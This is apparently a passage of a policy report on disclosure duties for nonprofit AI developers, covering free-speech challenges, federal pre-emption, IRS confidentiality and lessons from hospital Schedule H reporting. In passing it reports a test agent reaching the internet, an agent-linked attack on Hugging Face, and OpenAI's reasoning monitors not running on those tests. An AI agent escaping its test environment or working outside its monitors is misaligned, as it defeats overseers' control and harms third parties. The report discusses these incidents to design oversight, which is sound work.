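Even the safest duties might not survive a legal challenge. In the climate case, the trial judge treated both the emissions data and the risk reports as commercial speech, according to Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2025). The appeal judges disagreed with him about the risk reports. One of them, Judge Bennett, would have blocked the emissions duties too, because he didn't think data counted as commercial speech just because investors might find it useful. His view would especially threaten rules about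 charities, which have no investors.

Facts about governance can also become controversial. Illinois requires many nonprofits to publish totals for the race, gender and other characteristics of their directors and officers. Miller (2026) reports in *Appeals court revives Trump challenge to Illinois’ nonprofit diversity disclosure law* that the Seventh Circuit revived a challenge to that law on 18 November 2026. The trial judge had dismissed much of the litigation, partly for lack of standing, and the challengers may still lose. A state would still be wise to ask an AI charity which of its directors also work for its partners, but not about their personal characteristics.

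### Federal action against state AI laws

A state duty that satisfies the First Amendment could still fail if federal law overrides it, which lawyers call pre-emption. Congress can override state law by statute, but it hasn't passed one for AI safety reporting. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some broadband funding. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement claiming that federal rules already override some state AI laws by implication. The privacy group EPIC objects that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

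An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a lawsuit can put pressure on a legislature to change one. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker version.

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum instead, so that states could keep rules that protect people more, but federal law would override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text of the new version isn't public.

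Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), which makes a federal floor more likely than a ban on state rules. Any bill this Congress doesn't pass will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress that meets in January, and the president can veto it. A three-year limit on state laws is still under debate. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected at a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

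The bill's original version would have left in place laws that apply to everyone, which probably include an attorney general's ordinary power to demand a charity's records. A special duty for charities that train frontier models would be easier to challenge, because it singles out AI developers even if the legislature puts it in the charity code. A state could reduce this risk by requiring every large charity to report on the companies it controls. That would cover the OpenAI Foundation without mentioning AI, but it would also mean extra paperwork for hospitals and universities.

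### What the IRS can share

Putting AI questions on Form 990 would avoid the conflict between state and federal law, but the IRS might be the wrong agency to hold the answers. The federal tax code makes tax returns and related information confidential unless it provides an exception, and an IRS employee who deliberately leaks them commits a crime. Congress made an exception for most of a charity's Form 990. A schedule about dangerous capabilities would need to stay outside that exception to remain confidential, and the IRS then generally couldn't share it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or California's Office of Emergency Services.

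Some narrow exceptions would help in a crisis or a prosecution. The IRS can warn law enforcement when someone is in imminent danger of death or injury, and prosecutors can ask a judge for tax records in a criminal case. State charity officials can make a written request for certain information, such as a proposal to revoke a charity's exemption and the related returns. They can use it only to administer laws that regulate charities, so an attorney general probably couldn't use it to seek a fine under SB 53. The IRS also requires states to follow strict rules for protecting the information, and few states have found the arrangement worth the effort.

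Suppose the invented charity described its near miss, in which a test agent reached the internet, on a confidential schedule. When an IRS examiner read it a year later, the danger would have passed, so the examiner couldn't rely on the emergency exception to tell California, even if the same faulty server was still in use.

These restrictions bind the IRS, not the charity, which is free to give its own report to anyone. A legislature could therefore require the charity to send the confidential part directly to the attorney general and an agency that understands AI, and to send the IRS only what belongs in a public tax return. OpenAI Group is an ordinary taxable company, so its entire tax return is confidential, and a state that wanted to know what it paid the Foundation would have to ask the Group or the Foundation.

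## Should nonprofits carry heavier duties than companies?

A state that can lawfully require disclosure still has to decide who must disclose. The AI laws apply to charities and companies alike, and charity law adds duties that mostly concern money. People disagree about whether charities should have to report more than companies, less, or the same amount. Some think reports matter less than the power to stop a model's release.

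### Four positions

The case for heavier duties begins with the tax subsidy. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the plan to revise Form 990, he said that "public money and tax-exempt status demand public accountability", according to eJewishPhilanthropy's *What do looming changes to 990 Forms mean for nonprofits?*

Legal scholars put more weight on the charity's purpose. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes OpenAI as "not just another tech behemoth" but a set of entities constructed to advance a charity's legal purposes. *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, by Chan Loui and Horwitz, argues that OpenAI's charity had to receive fair market value, become independent of the company and keep its purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. These arguments concern assets and control, but they also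 support disclosure, because outsiders can't tell whether a charity received a fair price without seeing the figures.

In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), two members of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, called on the Securities and Exchange Commission to delay OpenAI's share sale, or attach conditions to it, until the company fully disclosed its governance risks. They said OpenAI operates under "constraints no technology company faces". The OpenAI Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the company's directors, and no independent appraiser had confirmed that the stake was a fair exchange for what the charity gave up.

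Their argument is mostly about protecting investors, so OpenAI could satisfy it by warning in its prospectus that the Foundation might hold back a profitable model.

Supporters of equal duties argue that a model that can help someone attack a power grid is equally dangerous whether a charity or a company developed it. American and European AI laws mostly impose the same duties on both, apart from the revenue thresholds in US state laws.

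The case for lighter duties usually rests on openness or size. Ai2, for example, already lets outside researchers examine its data and code. It doesn't appear to have asked for an exemption, but European lawmakers accepted a similar argument when they excused open-source developers from some paperwork. However, openness doesn't replace testing a model before its release. Small laboratories can also argue that reporting takes researchers' time away from research.

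Campaigners who prioritise control point out that a developer can publish an alarming report and release the model anyway. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees opposed a plan that would have moved control of AGI from the charity to a for-profit company. After the reorganisation, Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) called the charity's oversight perhaps the most important mechanism for keeping the company to its mission.

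The evidence on control is mixed. The Safety and Security Committee formally requested two delays, but it didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors of the agents' reasoning didn't run on the tests that led to the attack. A chapter of the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* argues that corporate governance tools have failed to prevent "amoral drift" at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and will continue to fail.

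Control also depends on disclosure, because without it outsiders can't tell whether the charity is exercising that control. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to publish the board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports a comparison with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. Critics say that foundation has a fully independent board and long-established norms of transparency.

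These positions are partly compatible. A model's danger doesn't depend on who owns it, so every developer of a comparable model could have the same safety duties. But only a charity has to explain how it uses tax-favoured assets, or how it supervises a company on the public's behalf. Extra reporting duties for charities could be limited to those subjects. It is less clear whether such reports would achieve much, and the best evidence comes from hospitals.

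### What hospitals report on Schedule H

American nonprofit hospitals are charities that do much the same work as their for-profit competitors. They must file Schedule H with their Form 990 to explain how they benefit their communities. *The Evolution of Community Benefit* points out that for-profit and government hospitals don't have to file it. Schedule H is therefore a direct precedent for giving charities heavier duties than companies.

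The IRS created Schedule H, the part of the Form 990 annual return that nonprofit hospitals fill in, after Senator Charles Grassley questioned whether hospitals were earning their tax exemptions. Full reporting began in 2009. A hospital reports what it spends on free care for patients who qualify for financial assistance, on treating Medicaid patients at a loss (Medicaid is public insurance for people with low incomes), and on other subsidised services. It also reports community health programmes, professional training and research. *Association of State Medicaid Expansion With Hospital Community Benefit Spending* notes that hospitals also list unpaid bills from patients who never applied for free care, but the IRS doesn't count these as community benefit.

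The IRS adopted definitions and categories that the Catholic Health Association, a hospital group, had developed. This was practical because many hospitals kept their records that way. But the categories mostly measure spending, on the assumption that spending improves health. If a charity reported only how much it spent on AI safety, readers similarly couldn't tell whether the spending made AI safer.

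Hospitals have also used Schedule H for publicity. The American Hospital Association's *Results from 2020 Tax-Exempt Hospitals’ Schedule H Community Benefit Reports* (2023) used the filings to claim nearly $130 billion in benefits for 2020. That total seems to include losses on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, but the IRS doesn't count those losses as community benefit.

### What the federal auditors found

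*Tax Administration* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), traces many of the problems with Schedule H to the law behind it. Until 1969, a hospital had to treat poor patients free or below cost as far as it could afford to. The IRS then dropped that requirement and listed six factors that could show community benefit, such as an emergency room open to everyone or a board drawn from the community. A hospital doesn't have to meet all six, and the IRS judges each case on its "facts and circumstances".

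Hospitals had to give specific information on only three of the six factors. They could describe the other three in their own words or leave them out, and the IRS omitted these descriptions from the data files it released to researchers. An organisation with several hospitals reported one total for all of them. In GAO's example, five hospitals together report $24 million, but two might have spent $12 million each and the other three nothing.

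GAO counted the hospital organisations that reported little or no community benefit:

| Reported spending on community benefit | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 45 | 30 |
| Less than 1% of expenses | 142 | 137 | 108 |

Some of the hospitals counted as spending nothing had left the section blank, so they may have provided benefits without reporting them. Either way, the returns gave the IRS a reason to question the hospitals.

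Since 2010, the law has required the IRS to review every tax-exempt hospital's community benefit at least once every three years. In the financial years 2015 to 2019, the IRS carried out more than 4,700 reviews and referred almost 1,000 hospitals for audit. It couldn't tell the Government Accountability Office whether any of those referrals concerned too little community benefit, because its case system had no code for that problem. It also hadn't revoked any hospital's exemption for providing too little community benefit in the previous ten years.

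GAO also sent the IRS a list of 37 hospitals that had reported zero or negative spending for 2016. The IRS had referred 21 of them for an audit or a lesser check, but always for other reasons. It hadn't referred the other 16, because they met the more specific requirements in the 2010 health reform law.

The specific requirements in the 2010 law had better results. A tax-exempt hospital must publish a written financial assistance policy, assess local health needs, and limit what it charges poorer patients and how it collects their debts. IRS staff checked whether hospitals met these duties, sent more than 300 written advisories and imposed a tax on 40 hospitals. The share of hospitals that reported having a compliant financial assistance policy rose from 16% in 2014 to 62% in 2016.

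Hospitals self-reported, and part of the rise probably came from detailed rules that took full effect around then. Even so, the IRS enforced the duties its staff could check against a clear rule and did little about the vague one. A rule requiring an AI charity to explain how its model "benefits humanity" would probably fail in the same way. Officials could much more easily check whether the charity had published a test result by a given date.

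Later changes have been modest. The IRS added an audit code in 2021 and told reviewers to record their reasoning on community benefit. It decided not to require separate figures for each hospital, because the tax exemption belongs to the whole organisation and the work would burden hospitals. By early 2025 Congress had still not defined community benefit, and GAO still considered Schedule H too unclear. An AI charity that published one risk summary for five models would similarly make it hard for readers to see the risks of each model.

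### Whether reporting changed what hospitals did

Many states had their own reporting rules before the federal schedule began. *State-Level Community Benefit Regulation and Nonprofit Hospitals' Provision of Community Benefits* (Singh, Young and colleagues, 2018) compared about 1,800 hospitals a year under different state rules from 2009 to 2011. In 2011, hospitals spent an average of 6.7% of their operating expenses on community benefit in states with no such rules, 7.6% in states that required only a report, and 8.2% in states that required a report and something more.

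After adjusting for factors such as hospital size, teaching status and local income, Singh and colleagues found that a reporting rule was associated with about 0.75 percentage points more spending. For a hospital with expenses of $500 million, that is $3.75 million a year. But reporting was also associated with about 0.1 percentage points less spending on community health programmes such as prevention. Hospitals spent only 0.47% of their expenses on these programmes to begin with, so the difference was about a fifth.

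The comparison can't show that the reports caused the difference. Every state in the study had adopted its rules before the national figures began, so the study couldn't compare hospitals before and after the rules. States that pass such laws may already have had more generous hospitals. The researchers tried to correct for this by counting the treatments each state makes insurers cover, as a sign of how readily it regulates health care. They described the overall results for reporting as mixed. Only a requirement to assess local health needs was consistently associated with higher spending.

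Every hospital in the data also filed the federal Schedule H, so the study provides some evidence about the effect of an additional state report, but not about what hospitals would have done without Schedule H.

Minimum spending rules have a worse record. Singh and colleagues describe an earlier study of Texas, which found that a minimum for free care didn't raise the total, because some hospitals already spending above the minimum cut back. In Illinois, researchers compared nonprofit hospitals that had to meet a minimum with for-profit and public hospitals that didn't. The Maxwell School's *Rothbart Study on Charity Care Provision and Nonprofit Hospital Performance* reports no evidence that the nonprofits increased free care on average. A law that required AI developers to run, say, three dangerous-capability tests could likewise lead a developer that now runs ten to drop some of them.

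Schedule H has been more clearly successful as a source of information. *Nonprofit Hospital Community Benefit in the U.S.* (Rozier, 2020) reviewed a decade of research and credited the new requirements with greater transparency and accountability. Without the schedule, Singh and colleagues would have had no uniform national figures to study. Better information is a benefit, though a smaller one than better care for patients.

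### Returns that report no fundraising costs

Reports can also be wrong. Donors and charity-rating groups often look at how much of a charity's spending goes on its programmes, so charities have a reason to make their fundraising costs look small. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, Scripps Howard News Service found that 15,389 nonprofits with budgets of at least $1 million, or 41% of all nonprofits of that size, reported spending nothing on fundraising. Some of these returns may have been accurate, since a nonprofit funded by fees might not raise donations.

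*Misreporting Fundraising* (Keating, Parsons and Roberts, 2006) studied nonprofits that had certainly raised money, because each had hired a telemarketing firm that had to report its campaigns to state regulators. The researchers compared those reports with the nonprofits' Form 990s. Of the annual returns, 16% showed no fundraising costs, and another 20% appeared to understate them.

In New York, telemarketers kept 73 cents of every dollar they raised for nonprofits between 1994 and 2001. Keating and colleagues give the example of a nonprofit whose telemarketer raises $25,000 and keeps $18,750. If the nonprofit reports only the $6,250 it receives, programmes appear to make up 69% of its spending, compared with 58% if it correctly reports the full $25,000 and the telemarketer's fee.

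Smaller nonprofits, those with less accounting expertise and those without an audit were more likely to make this error, so Keating and colleagues blamed inexperience more than deceit. Their sample included many police and fire support groups that weren't charities, so the rates may differ for charities alone. Other researchers have found signs of self-interest. The University of Texas at Austin's *Manager Pay Level Drives Misreporting of Nonprofit Financial Performance* (2020) describes work by Eric Chan and Xinyu Zhang linking inflated programme spending to managers' pay.

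Related charities can each file a correct return and still give a misleading picture of the group. One may raise money for all the others, which then truthfully report almost no fundraising costs. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Study Examines Causes Behind Reporting Errors on Federal Tax Returns* reports a proposal to make such groups file one combined return. If such a rule had been in place and had covered for-profit subsidiaries, readers could have followed the cost of OpenAI's laboratory after it moved out of the charity in 2019.

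Keating and colleagues could find the errors because someone else had reported the same events. An AI regulator would also need records from someone other than the charity. It could compare a charity's figure for training computation with its cloud supplier's records, or the charity's test scores with an outside tester's. For incidents, the second record might come from the victim, as it did after the attack on Hugging Face.

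### How far hospitals resemble AI laboratories

Nonprofit hospitals and AI charities both do specialised work that tax officials struggle to judge, can belong to complicated groups of organisations, and compete with companies. But a hospital can show much of its benefit by counting the patients it treated for free, whereas an AI laboratory has to report on harm that may never happen. A year without a serious incident could mean that the laboratory's safeguards worked or that nobody tested them.

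Frontier developers' reports would also be harder to compare. An official can see that a hospital's spending of 0.5% is unusually low because there are thousands of other hospitals. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and hardly any are charities, so nobody can say what a normal report looks like. But officials could read every report closely, which the IRS could never do for hospitals.

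If a hospital provides too little free care one year, the IRS can press it to do better the next, but a charity can't recall a dangerous model that people have already downloaded. An annual schedule like Schedule H would therefore suit information about governance and partners better than warnings about a model.

Hospital law combines equal duties with heavier ones for charities. Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must meet the same federal health and safety standards whether they are charities or companies. Charitable hospitals must also file Schedule H, which covers only what they do in return for their tax exemption. An AI law could likewise set the same basic duties for nonprofits and companies, and require nonprofits to report separately on what they do in return for their exemption.

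### What the reports would cost a small laboratory

The last major redesign of Form 990, for 2008, added to the burden on some nonprofits, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nonprofits Need to Brace for Planned Tax Reporting Revisions* (2026). The IRS has to consult the public on how to limit the burden before it introduces another redesign. Rachel Sumekh, who runs a group that works with Jewish human service agencies, told eJewishPhilanthropy that more reporting leaves staff less time to help clients.

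No published estimate seems to exist for the kind of AI report described for the invented charity, but a rough one is possible. Suppose a nonprofit laboratory has 25 employees who each work 1,800 hours a year, and it releases one model a year. It uses existing tests and runs no trials with volunteers. The hours are assumptions:

| Task | Hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training records and intended uses | 20 | One person for half a week |
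| Capability tests | 320 | Two engineers for four weeks |
| Risk assessment | 120 | One scientist for three weeks |
| Board papers and minutes | 40 | One person for a week |
| Legal review and redaction | 60 | One lawyer for a week and a half |
| Partners, gifts and conflicts of interest | 40 | One person for a week |
| Incident log | 100 | Two hours a week for 50 weeks |
| Total | 700 | About 0.4 of a full-time job |

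This is about 1.6% of the laboratory's 45,000 working hours. At $100 an hour, it would cost $70,000, plus the cost of computing for the tests. The true figure could easily be half or twice as much.

The time required depends heavily on the number of releases. If the laboratory published four models a year and repeated the first five tasks for each, it would need 2,380 hours, or 5.3% of its working time. A laboratory with five employees would spend nearly 8% of its time on a single release. For the invented charity, with $80 million a year, even $200,000 would be a small expense.

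Capability tests take up nearly half of the 700 hours. A rule could allow developers whose models are far below the frontier to state that they ran no such tests, which would cut the work to 380 hours or less and deprive readers of little of value. This is the best argument for lighter duties, but it applies to a small company with a small model as much as to a charity.

### The attraction of becoming a company

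If charities had heavier duties than companies, some founders would form a company instead, and some existing charities would move their work into one. The cost of the paperwork probably wouldn't be the deciding factor. OpenAI, for example, set up a company because it needed investors' money. A founder might worry more about having to publish a divided board vote, which a competing company could keep private, than about the cost of paperwork.

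Hospitals have a stronger reason than AI laboratories to remain charities. GAO cites an estimate that hospitals' tax exemption was worth $24.6 billion in 2011. Nonprofits still made up slightly more than half of community hospitals in 2020, after more than a decade of reporting on Schedule H. A laboratory that spends everything it receives has little profit to tax, so it would lose mainly its donors' tax deductions and any grants reserved for charities if it became a company.

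Giving every developer the same safety duties would remove much of this incentive, because founders couldn't avoid capability tests by forming a company instead of a nonprofit. They could still avoid the additional questions about charitable assets and supervision. That is reasonable for a company that never had a charity's assets or tax advantages, but lawmakers would need to stop an existing charity from avoiding those questions by switching to a company structure.

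### The fear of selective enforcement

A government can also use reporting duties against groups it dislikes. In an announcement reproduced by TaxProf Blog, the Treasury says its planned changes to Form 990 are meant to improve transparency, strengthen tax administration, detect misconduct and hold wrongdoers accountable. Bessent also spoke of stopping people from hiding "fraud, abuse and extremist activity" behind complicated nonprofit arrangements.

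Critics worry about who will decide what counts as extremist. According to eJewishPhilanthropy, fiscal sponsorship, the plan's main subject, has become more common, particularly among liberal funders, and conservatives have criticised it. At about the same time, the government filed fraud charges against the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, over payments to informants in far-right groups. Brian Mittendorf, a nonprofit accounting scholar, wondered whether the new form would provide better information or was "just for the sake of targeting a handful of organizations". Basil Smikle, who teaches nonprofit management at Columbia University, hoped the form would help the authorities trace money for extremist groups, but warned that different administrations would define extremism differently.

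The Treasury's plan isn't about AI, and the government may well have honest reasons for it, since the public often can't see who is behind a sponsored project. The same powers could still be a problem for AI charities, because one administration might look hardest at groups that want stricter AI laws and another at groups that oppose them. Testers would be especially vulnerable, because a tax investigation could take up most of a small organisation's time even if it found nothing wrong.

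Vague duties make selective enforcement easier. Because the law never set a minimum amount of community benefit, the IRS could ignore hospitals that reported none. A hostile official could use the same vagueness to pursue one charity and leave a similar one alone. A duty to publish specific test results within a fixed number of days leaves officials less room for favouritism.

A regulator could also check a random sample of reports, as tax agencies sometimes do. With so few charities near the frontier, it would be simpler to check all of them every year and publish the results, including cases where the regulator found nothing wrong.
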